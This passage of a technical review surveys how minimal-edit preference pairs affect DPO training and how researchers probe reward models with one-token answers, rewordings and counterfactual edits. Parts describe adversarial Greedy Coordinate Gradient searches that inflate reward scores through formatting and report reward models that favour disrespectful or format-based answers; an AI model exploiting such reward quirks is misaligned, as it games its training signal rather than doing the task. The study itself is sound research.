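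| Pairs | Average character edits | DPO, June version | DPO, August version | Best objective, June version | Best objective, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 1,108 | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| On-policy judge | 1,258 | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Off-policy judge | 1,203 | +1.10 | +4.30 | +2.70 | +4.80 |
| Stronger preferred | 1,607 | −5.00 | −3.10 | +2.45 | +5.05 |

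The most informative comparison is between CLAIR and "stronger preferred", because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers in both. Training with DPO on CLAIR's revisions improved the model, while training on the fresh answers in "stronger preferred" made it worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the controlled contrast is a major driver of performance.

The evidence that small edits themselves help is weaker. CLAIR's pairs are only 12 percent closer in character edits than the on-policy pairs. With DPO, the on-policy pairs did better on both versions of the test. They also gave the largest gain on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, 7.6 points compared with 5.1 for CLAIR with APO-zero. And because the prompt asked GPT-4 Turbo to improve clarity, correctness and engagement, even a very short revision could combine changes made for all three reasons.

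Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters most, and that increasing the contrast helps mainly because it tends to improve that response. In their experiments, improving the chosen responses consistently improved the model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. The CLAIR comparison is hard to reconcile with this argument unless GPT-4 Turbo's revisions were much better than the answers it wrote from scratch.

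Pan and colleagues also point out that DPO lacks a learning signal when the chosen and rejected responses come from nearly the same distribution. This depends on how often each response wins, not on how similar the texts are, so it isn't an objection to one-token pairs. If the "Canberra" sentence is the chosen response in 90 percent of the labels and the rejected one in 10 percent, the two distributions are very different, even though the sentences differ in only one word.

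### How much of the difference is useful

Some researchers look for pairs with the largest possible gap in quality, and others for pairs that are almost the same. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes this conflict and argues that neither is the right goal, because the ideal rejected response depends on how the starting model needs to change. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, instead combine the two goals in one score:

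DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1).

Here r is the gap between the two responses' scores under an existing reward model, e is the number of token edits between them, and p is the gap between their log-probabilities under the starting model. The numerator stands for the useful difference and the denominator for the total difference.

When two pairs have the same reward gap of 0.04, the numerator is 0.01 for both. A pair with e = 400 and p = 50 then scores about 0.00002, while a one-token pair with p = 1 scores about 0.0033, or 150 times as much.

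Huang and Goyal trained three small language models on datasets with different average scores and measured the improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlations with improvement were:

| Property of the training pairs | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
| DCRM | 0.59 |
| Reward gap | 0.43 |
| Edit distance | −0.51 |
| Gap in log-probability | −0.55 |

More similar pairs thus went with better results, though the datasets also differed in other ways, such as which models wrote the responses. A selection experiment gives more direct evidence. LLaMA-2-7B started with a win rate of 12.6 percent on AlpacaEval and reached 22.4 percent after training on the pairs with the highest DCRM. It reached only 14.8 percent when the researchers left out the reward gap and chose the most similar pairs, since choosing for similarity alone removes useful differences along with the noise. When they left out edit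 distance instead, the model reached 24.0 percent but did worse on ArenaHard.

To study what the models learned, Huang and Goyal also had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the responses in a sample of pairs. Depending on the dataset, only 36 to 45 percent of these differences were desirable, such as the chosen response being more truthful. The trained models picked up differences roughly in proportion to how often they appeared in the data. In one dataset, the chosen response always came from Gemma and the rejected one from Mistral, and the chosen responses contained more emojis. Models trained on it also came to use more emojis.

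DCRM can't identify the intended reason for a preference, because it relies on the existing reward model to judge which differences are desirable. The Canberra pair would score highly whether that reward model preferred "Canberra" for its truth or for its length.

### Giving changed tokens more weight

Another approach changes the loss to give more weight to the tokens that differ. *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) argues that DPO already raises token probabilities precisely where two solutions differ. This holds up to the first difference, because the same token after the same text contributes equally to both responses and cancels. After that point, identical tokens follow different texts, so they no longer cancel exactly.

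Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting side effects in *TD-DPO*. They trained models for conversations with autistic children, in which a therapist shouldn't praise a wrong answer or follow the child off the topic. A language model wrote one response in each training pair by minimally rewriting the other. Their method doubles the weight of changed tokens in the rejected response and halves the weight of shared ones. DPO changed the probabilities of shared tokens more than this method did. It also increased the average length of replies to test prompts from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens and raised repeated four-word sequences from 1.0 to 4.1 percent. With their method, replies averaged 7.8 tokens and 92.3 percent avoided sycophancy, compared with 86.8 percent for DPO.

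They also tested whether minimal editing mattered, by dropping the instruction to change as little as possible. Across five training methods, the instruction improved results by 1.1 to 4.4 points, or two to eight replies on a test of 182 conversations. Even with the instruction, the two sides of a training pair were only 37 percent similar on average.

This test can't show whether the models learned the intended reason. In every test conversation, the child has just said something wrong or evasive, so a model that never affirmed anything could get a perfect score. A second dataset is more informative because it includes correct suggestions that the model should accept. The new method reached 73.5 percent accuracy on that dataset and DPO reached 70.8 percent, a much smaller lead than on the main test.

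In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked on a task where the intended reason for the preference is easier to state. Their models read a text and output a structured record, such as the entities in a scientific abstract and the relations between them. The chosen record comes from human annotators. The rejected record is often a copy in which the researchers replaced a single label with one the model tends to confuse it with. Most of the other tokens are brackets, quotation marks and field names.

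After supervised training, ordinary DPO on these pairs made no difference to results on clinical text, averaged over six models and three scores. When Fodeh and colleagues added a term that directly raises the probability of tokens in the correct record that the model is unsure about, the average rose by 3.8 points. On relations in scientific text, DPO raised the average by 0.6 points and the new method raised it by 7.9. The added term is ordinary supervised training on selected tokens, so some of the improvement may not come from comparing two records.

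Even here, a model could fit many pairs by using a label it had underused more often, without understanding the text any better. That probably doesn't fully explain the results on new text, because the scoring penalizes misplaced labels as well as missing ones.

*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary pairs but assumes that a Bradley-Terry preference applies to every token. In one version, a token's score is the expected reward if the model writes that token and the starting model finishes the response. This is the same kind of quantity as Q in Pivotal Token Search, but *TokenRatio* does not measure it. The method starts from a label for the whole response and treats each token in the chosen response as preferable to the token at the same position in the rejected one. It raised the average over six benchmarks from DPO's 66.2 to 70.5 for Llama 3 8B and from 59.3 to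 61.0 for Mistral 7B.

The token-level preferences come from the assumption rather than the labels. If GPT-4o's competition solution were the chosen response, this method would treat "(a)" as a preferred token, even though sampling showed that the token lowered the chance of success. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that naively dividing the label could favor choices that look good locally but are worse overall. They correct for the different texts that precede the two tokens, which reduces the problem but doesn't reveal each token's effect.

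The assumption also fits one-token pairs badly, because it makes the probability of preferring a response the product of the probabilities for its tokens. The two sentences about Australia's capital share five words before the city, and comparing a word with itself gives a probability of one half. The formula therefore caps the probability of preferring "Canberra" at 1 in 32, even if every annotator prefers it. This harms training less than it might seem to, because the five shared words add only a constant to the loss.

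### Training on the correction alone

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that concentrating training on a few tokens helps, although its method doesn't compare responses. The paper trained Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about its reasoning, such as thinking in Chinese or avoiding commas. An editor, either a script or GPT-5, found the first place where the reasoning broke the instruction and replaced as little as possible, on average less than two tokens. The model then continued from the corrected text, and the process repeated until the reasoning complied. Training raised the probability of the replacement tokens and otherwise kept the model close to its original behavior.

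As a comparison, they trained the same model on the same corrected texts but made it imitate every token. The table shows the percentage of responses that followed the instruction, along with accuracy on olympiad mathematics without any such instruction:

| Training | Trained instructions | New kinds of instruction | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Imitating the whole corrected text | 40 | 5 | 61 |
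| Imitating complete GPT-5 responses | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Edits only, fixed dataset | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Edits only, renewed during training | 97 | 34 | 59 |

Training on the edits alone produced 87 percent compliance, compared with 40 percent for imitating the same texts in full. Both methods used the same data, so this is much better evidence for concentration than the phi-4 ablation. The edit-only method also penalized drift from the original model, but it still beat full imitation when that penalty was removed. The result is not evidence about preference pairs, however, because the loss never uses the token that the editor replaced. Yakovleva and colleagues leave a comparison with DPO to future work.

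The last two rows show that a model can get better at the trained instructions without getting better at learning the general reason. Renewing the edits as the model improved raised compliance with the trained instructions from 87 to 97 percent but halved compliance with new kinds of instructions, from 68 to 34 percent. The researchers suggest that the renewed edits focused more and more on the remaining errors in the six trained categories, while the fixed dataset kept the full range of the original model's mistakes.

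Another experiment used edits to teach a more general skill. The model had to draft an answer, check it against a constraint in the prompt, such as a forbidden word, and revise it if it failed. The editor corrected faulty checks, failed revisions and missing steps. For prompts with one constraint, accuracy rose from 85 to 96 percent on the three kinds of constraint used in training. On other kinds it went from 93 to 91 percent, which is within the margin of error. The model carried out the procedure in 92 percent of responses, but its checks often missed violations. It flagged and revised only 18 percent of the 631 first drafts that broke a constraint.

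## Tests of finished reward models with single tokens and small edits

Researchers can test a finished reward model directly to find which properties of a response it has learned to reward. They write a response, score it with the model, change something and score it again. No annotator has to label anything, and the difference between the scores gives the size of the preference as well as its direction.

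### Scoring every one-token answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models on the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer, about 128,000 answers for the models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and most were near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025.

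Any two of these answers form a one-token pair, so 128,000 scores are enough to determine a model's preference on about 8 billion pairs. A computer can easily produce those scores, whereas nobody could collect human labels for that many pairs.

Two of the models came from the same developer, who trained them on the same preference data. One started from Gemma and the other from Llama:

| | Gemma-based model | Llama-based model |
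|---|---|---|
| Among the highest scores | "LOVE" (4.56), "felicity" (4.47), "sonder" (4.22), "wonder" (4.09) | "freedom" (3.36), "LOVE" (3.25), "LIFE" (3.20), "imagination" (2.84) |
| Among the lowest scores | words for murder and rape, "Hitler", slurs | ".assertFalse" (−11.43), "homosexuals" (−11.31), other fragments of code |

("Sonder" is a word that a writer coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.)

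Scoring every token also reveals preferences that few people would think to test. The Llama-based model gives "LOVE" 3.25 points and "love" 2.28, so by the Bradley-Terry formula "LOVE" should win about 72 percent of comparisons between the two. The model doesn't always favor capital letters, though, since it scores "freedom" slightly above "Freedom".

The low score for "homosexuals" is part of a pattern in which several models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, even though the prompt asked for something great. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses of the training data, which would make them a spurious feature. They couldn't confirm this, because developers document their training data poorly.

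The models also disagreed with one another. To compare them with people, Christian and colleagues used a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation between a model and the users was 0.29, which means they would order two randomly chosen items the same way about 65 percent of the time. Between two models it was 0.55, or about 78 percent of the time. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The users are volunteers who also saw pictures of the items, so a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. The disagreement between models is harder to excuse, because developers often treat highly ranked reward models as interchangeable.

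### Changing the question

A model might score "love" highly because it answers the question well or simply because it is a pleasant word. Asking for the *worst* thing ever separates these explanations, as the Olympics question did for "Canberra" and "Sydney". Words with negative meanings scored higher under this prompt, so the scores depended on the question and not only on the pleasantness of the word.

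Some tokens, however, scored well under both prompts, including "sonder" and evasive answers such as "depends" and "impossible". Many others scored badly under both. Christian and colleagues also searched for the lowest-scoring two-token sequences, and the word "Jews" appeared in the results for both the greatest thing and the worst thing. If its low score for the greatest thing reflected a negative judgment, the word should have scored higher for the worst thing. The result looks more like a penalty for mentioning the group at all.

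The wording of the prompt affected how finely the models distinguished between words. When the prompt asked for the best thing, scores varied more among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only five of the models showed this reversal. Christian and colleagues point out that annotators usually pick the better response, never the worse one, and suggest that this may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses.

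More common words tended to get higher scores. The relationship was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are also more common in English, and after the researchers controlled for this, the relationship was significant in two, five and eight models, respectively. The evidence is therefore weak for "best" and fairly strong for "worst". If the effect carried over to the Canberra pair, it would favor "Sydney", which is the more common word and the wrong answer. But these are correlations across different words, and common words may be better answers for other reasons.

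Chatbots rarely give one-word answers, and small additions to such answers can change the score more than the choice of word does. Christian and colleagues adapted a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly replaces tokens to raise or lower its score. Each replacement keeps the response the same length, as in the steps from "It is Canberra" to "I think Sydney". For the Gemma-based model in the table, the search found "LOVE" surrounded by asterisks, the usual markup for bold type, which scored 9.05, compared with 4.56 for the bare word. That gap of 4.49 corresponds to a 99 percent preference, while the 22 best single tokens all score within 0.71 points of each other. The ranking of bare words may therefore be a poor guide to how the model scores the same words in a finished, formatted answer.

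### The same preferences on different base models

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" could be specific to one prompt or one developer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tested the same ten models with 54 versions of the prompt. It used a dictionary compiled by psychologists to identify agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "family"). When the prompt asked for something good, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. On average, the ten highest-ranked tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model.

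The difference exists before any reward-model training. Take the probability that a Llama language model gives a token, π_L, and the probability π_G that a Gemma model gives it. The researchers computed

½(π_L + π_G) · (log π_L − log π_G).

The second factor has the same form as DPO's implicit reward, with Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the trained one. The first factor keeps tokens that neither model would write from dominating the list. For the "greatest thing" prompt and the smallest Gemma model, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models tested.

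Since the ten finished reward models also differed in size, developer and training data, the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference pairs, loss and settings. The training data were Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. They tested all the models on the "greatest thing" prompt.

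With Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps and then stayed roughly constant. The largest changes in word scores brought the two models closer together. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy". Training on more pairs left a smaller gap, and removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. A third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, produced an even stronger preference for communion, and its gap with Llama remained even with the most training data.

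The two reward models were trained on the same labels, so the labels can't explain why one ranks "freedom" higher than the other does. As in the linear example, when several solutions fit the labels, the starting point can decide which one training reaches. The starting point may matter especially here, because few preference pairs are likely to compare freedom with love.

The experiment shows that a dataset of a size developers actually use can leave in place a difference in values that comes from the base model. It doesn't show that unlimited data would leave the same gap. The gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, so the pairs contain some evidence about these values. Two finished models trained on more than 630,000 pairs support the same conclusion, but their developer had used a training method designed to preserve abilities of the base model, which may have preserved its preferences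 too.

Llama and Gemma differ in many ways, including their size, architecture and pretraining text. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) studied a much smaller difference, the random seed used in pretraining. Reward models disagreed more on unfamiliar data when their base models were pretrained with different seeds than when they shared a seed. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

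Sharing a base model doesn't guarantee that reward models agree either. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten score layers on the same data over one frozen copy of Gemma. The variance among the ten scores for a given response averaged more than 4. That figure probably overstates how much the layers disagree about which response is better, since two layers whose scores differ by a constant rank responses identically.

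Base models also influence judgments of ordinary, full-length responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models favor text written by their own base model slightly more than other reward models do, even when the training data are taken into account. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that changing only the base model causes large differences in performance.

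### Rewording that should change nothing

In a one-token pair such as "Canberra" and "Sydney", a small edit should change the score. Many other edits should make no difference to which response wins. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 such changes to the examples in RewardBench. They fall into three groups:

- **Controlled changes** follow a template. One puts ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the response, and another adds spaces around punctuation.
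- **Naturalistic changes** imitate the noise in real text. They include typing errors, paraphrases by a language model, and translation into Spanish and back.
- **Changes for particular subjects** apply to code, mathematics or safety. One renames the variables in a program and strips out unnecessary spaces.

Most of these apply to both responses, so any loss of style affects the two equally. The measure is how often the model still ranks the correct response higher.

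Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, including three that read both responses and pick the better one. Accuracy dropped substantially across models and kinds of change, sometimes to below 50 percent. Larger models weren't reliably more robust to the changes. Among the seven models that score each response, the most accurate on the original examples lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

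In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong solution puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a model could rank all of them correctly without doing any mathematics. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95 percent to as low as 73 percent. A model that looked only at format would have fallen to nearly zero, so the content still decided most cases. But swapping the formats alone reversed a correct ranking on more than a fifth of the problems.

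Some of the "meaning-preserving" changes can alter the meaning. One deletes a random word from the prompt and a random word from the response. If the word deleted from the response is "not", the response makes the opposite claim. Wu and colleagues required the altered text to stay similar to the original by an automatic measure, but they acknowledge that the naturalistic changes don't guarantee the same meaning.

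They also trained a reward model to be less sensitive to wording. For each training response y with target score s, a language model wrote a paraphrase y′. The loss for that response was

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(y′))².

The added term pulls the scores of a response and its paraphrase together, like a tie between them. With α = 10, the results were:

| Category | Original examples: standard | Original examples: with paraphrases | Altered examples: standard | Altered examples: with paraphrases |
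|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The model trained with paraphrases lost less accuracy when the examples were altered, even in ways unlike paraphrasing. The drop was smaller partly because its accuracy on the original examples was lower in every category, but it still did better on the altered examples in three of the four categories. On Chat-Hard and Reasoning, though, it was barely more robust to paraphrases themselves. When each reward model was used to pick the best of 64 responses, or to supply the responses for further training, a language-model judge preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained model in up to 59 percent of cases.

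*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that small changes in wording can still reverse a reward model's preference, and attributes this to features that predict the label in the training data but change easily when the wording does.

### Edits that reverse a preference

An accuracy drop shows that a reward model responds to something it should ignore, but not what it does reward. A fair test of that has to compare complete responses, because standard training only uses the score at the end of a response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) found that the scores of standard reward models are largely incoherent before that point. Researchers therefore can't reliably measure the contribution of "Canberra" by scoring "The capital of Australia is" and then "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and taking the difference.

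Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start with two responses that a reward model has already compared. GPT-4o picks out the words in both responses that bear on an attribute, such as harmlessness or clarity, then rewrites the preferred response to be worse in that respect or the other response to be better. They repeat this for 15 attributes and check each time whether the reward model's preference flips. They call an edit that flips the preference a counterfactual and one that doesn't a semifactual.

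In their illustration, a user asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The reward model prefers advice to revise bonding types and practise with a friend over a vague suggestion to read a book. Changing "bonding types" to "some things" makes the advice less helpful and lowers its score, but the model still prefers it. Changing "practise with" to "copy from" makes the model prefer the vague suggestion. This suggests that harmlessness mattered more to this preference than helpfulness.

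The tests covered three small reward models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. The method found flips in both directions for 69 and 80 percent of comparisons on two datasets of short conversations, and for 33 percent on a dataset of longer responses. Random edits from GPT-4o produced such flips for 22, 21 and 4 percent.

The result most relevant to one-token pairs compares two of these models, which share an architecture but were trained on different data. Both preferred a response that declined to reveal a phone number's owner over one that tried to find out. The first model's preference flipped when the better response became less appropriate, less assertive or less relevant, among other changes. The second model had trained on data about harmful requests, and its preference flipped only with edits for sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model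 had a more trustworthy basis for the same choice. The original comparison couldn't have shown this, since both models chose the better response.

The method also revealed some preferences that developers would not want. In an example about betting on dog fights, making the cautious response disrespectful to the user raised its score. Jiang and colleagues found similar behavior in two models with 8 billion parameters.

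Whether a preference flips depends on both the edit and the winner's original lead. Suppose an edit lowers the winner's score by 2 points in two models. If the winner led by 3 points in one and by 1 point in the other, only the second preference flips, although both models are equally sensitive to the edit. Flip rates are therefore a poor way to compare how strongly two models reward an attribute. The change in score is more informative. *DynaCF* uses both measures to reweight pairs during training.

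### Rewriting twice

The change in score can again include the effect of edits that the rewriting model wasn't asked to make. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o almost always corrects typing errors, whatever else it is asked to do. If the original contains errors and the rewrite doesn't, part of the difference in score comes from the corrections.

Their solution is to rewrite the response a second time, restoring the attribute, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for politeness and subtracts 2 points for typing errors, and the original answer is polite but full of errors:

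| Version | Polite | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Rewritten to be impolite | no | no | 0 |
| Rewritten again to be polite | yes | no | 1 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −1 − 0 = −1, which suggests that the model penalizes politeness. Comparing the two rewrites gives 1 − 0 = 1, the correct effect. RATE averages the difference between the two rewrites over many responses.

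Reber and colleagues tested the correction on a property that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel. In one example, the original review scored −7.6, the version rewritten to start with a consonant scored −5.6, and the version changed back to a vowel also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives a difference of zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as they added more errors, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

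Using RATE on several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of longer and shorter responses did. They suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. That seems too strong as a general claim, because Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared two rewrites with each other, and the reward models they tested still chose the longer version far more often than people did. The studies used different models and measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other. A reward model can have a smaller length bias than simple comparisons suggest and still favor length more than people do.

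The proof that RATE's estimate is correct on average relies on two assumptions. One is that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. If making an answer polite also adds a friendly sentence worth half a point, and making it impolite adds nothing, the table's last score becomes 1.5 and so does the estimate. Many attributes have this problem. For example, a more helpful answer is usually longer.

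The other assumption is that the unintended changes don't interact with the attribute. Suppose politeness doesn't affect the reward for answers full of errors. The effect of politeness on the original answer's reward is then zero, but the RATE estimate is still 1, because both versions being compared are free of errors. Reber and colleagues present these assumptions as sufficient conditions and don't claim that they always hold.

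### From an edit to a reason

Replacing a single token avoids unintended changes to the rest of the text, but the new token still brings several properties with it. Suppose a finished reward model scores "Canberra" 2.5 points above "Sydney" on the capital question and "Sydney" 1.5 points above "Canberra" on the Olympics question. Averaged over the two questions, replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" raises the score by

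(2.5 − 1.5) / 2 = 0.5.

That average measures a preference for the word itself, perhaps because of its length. It leaves out a much larger effect, the (2.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 2 points that the correct answer gains from being correct or from something that accompanies correctness. The size of an average effect therefore depends on which prompts the researcher includes.

The 2 points could come from truth or from word association. A researcher could try to separate them with a prompt that repeatedly mentions Sydney before asking for the capital. If "Canberra" keeps its lead, simple association with the prompt's words becomes a less likely explanation. Someone has to think of the rival explanation before running such a test. None of the 15 attributes that Jiang and colleagues edited was formatting, so their method would not have targeted the bold type that added 4.49 points to "LOVE". Christian and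 colleagues found that effect with a search that tried replacements nobody had chosen in advance. Such a search needs no list of attributes, but its best results for longer answers were often ungrammatical strings that no chatbot would write.
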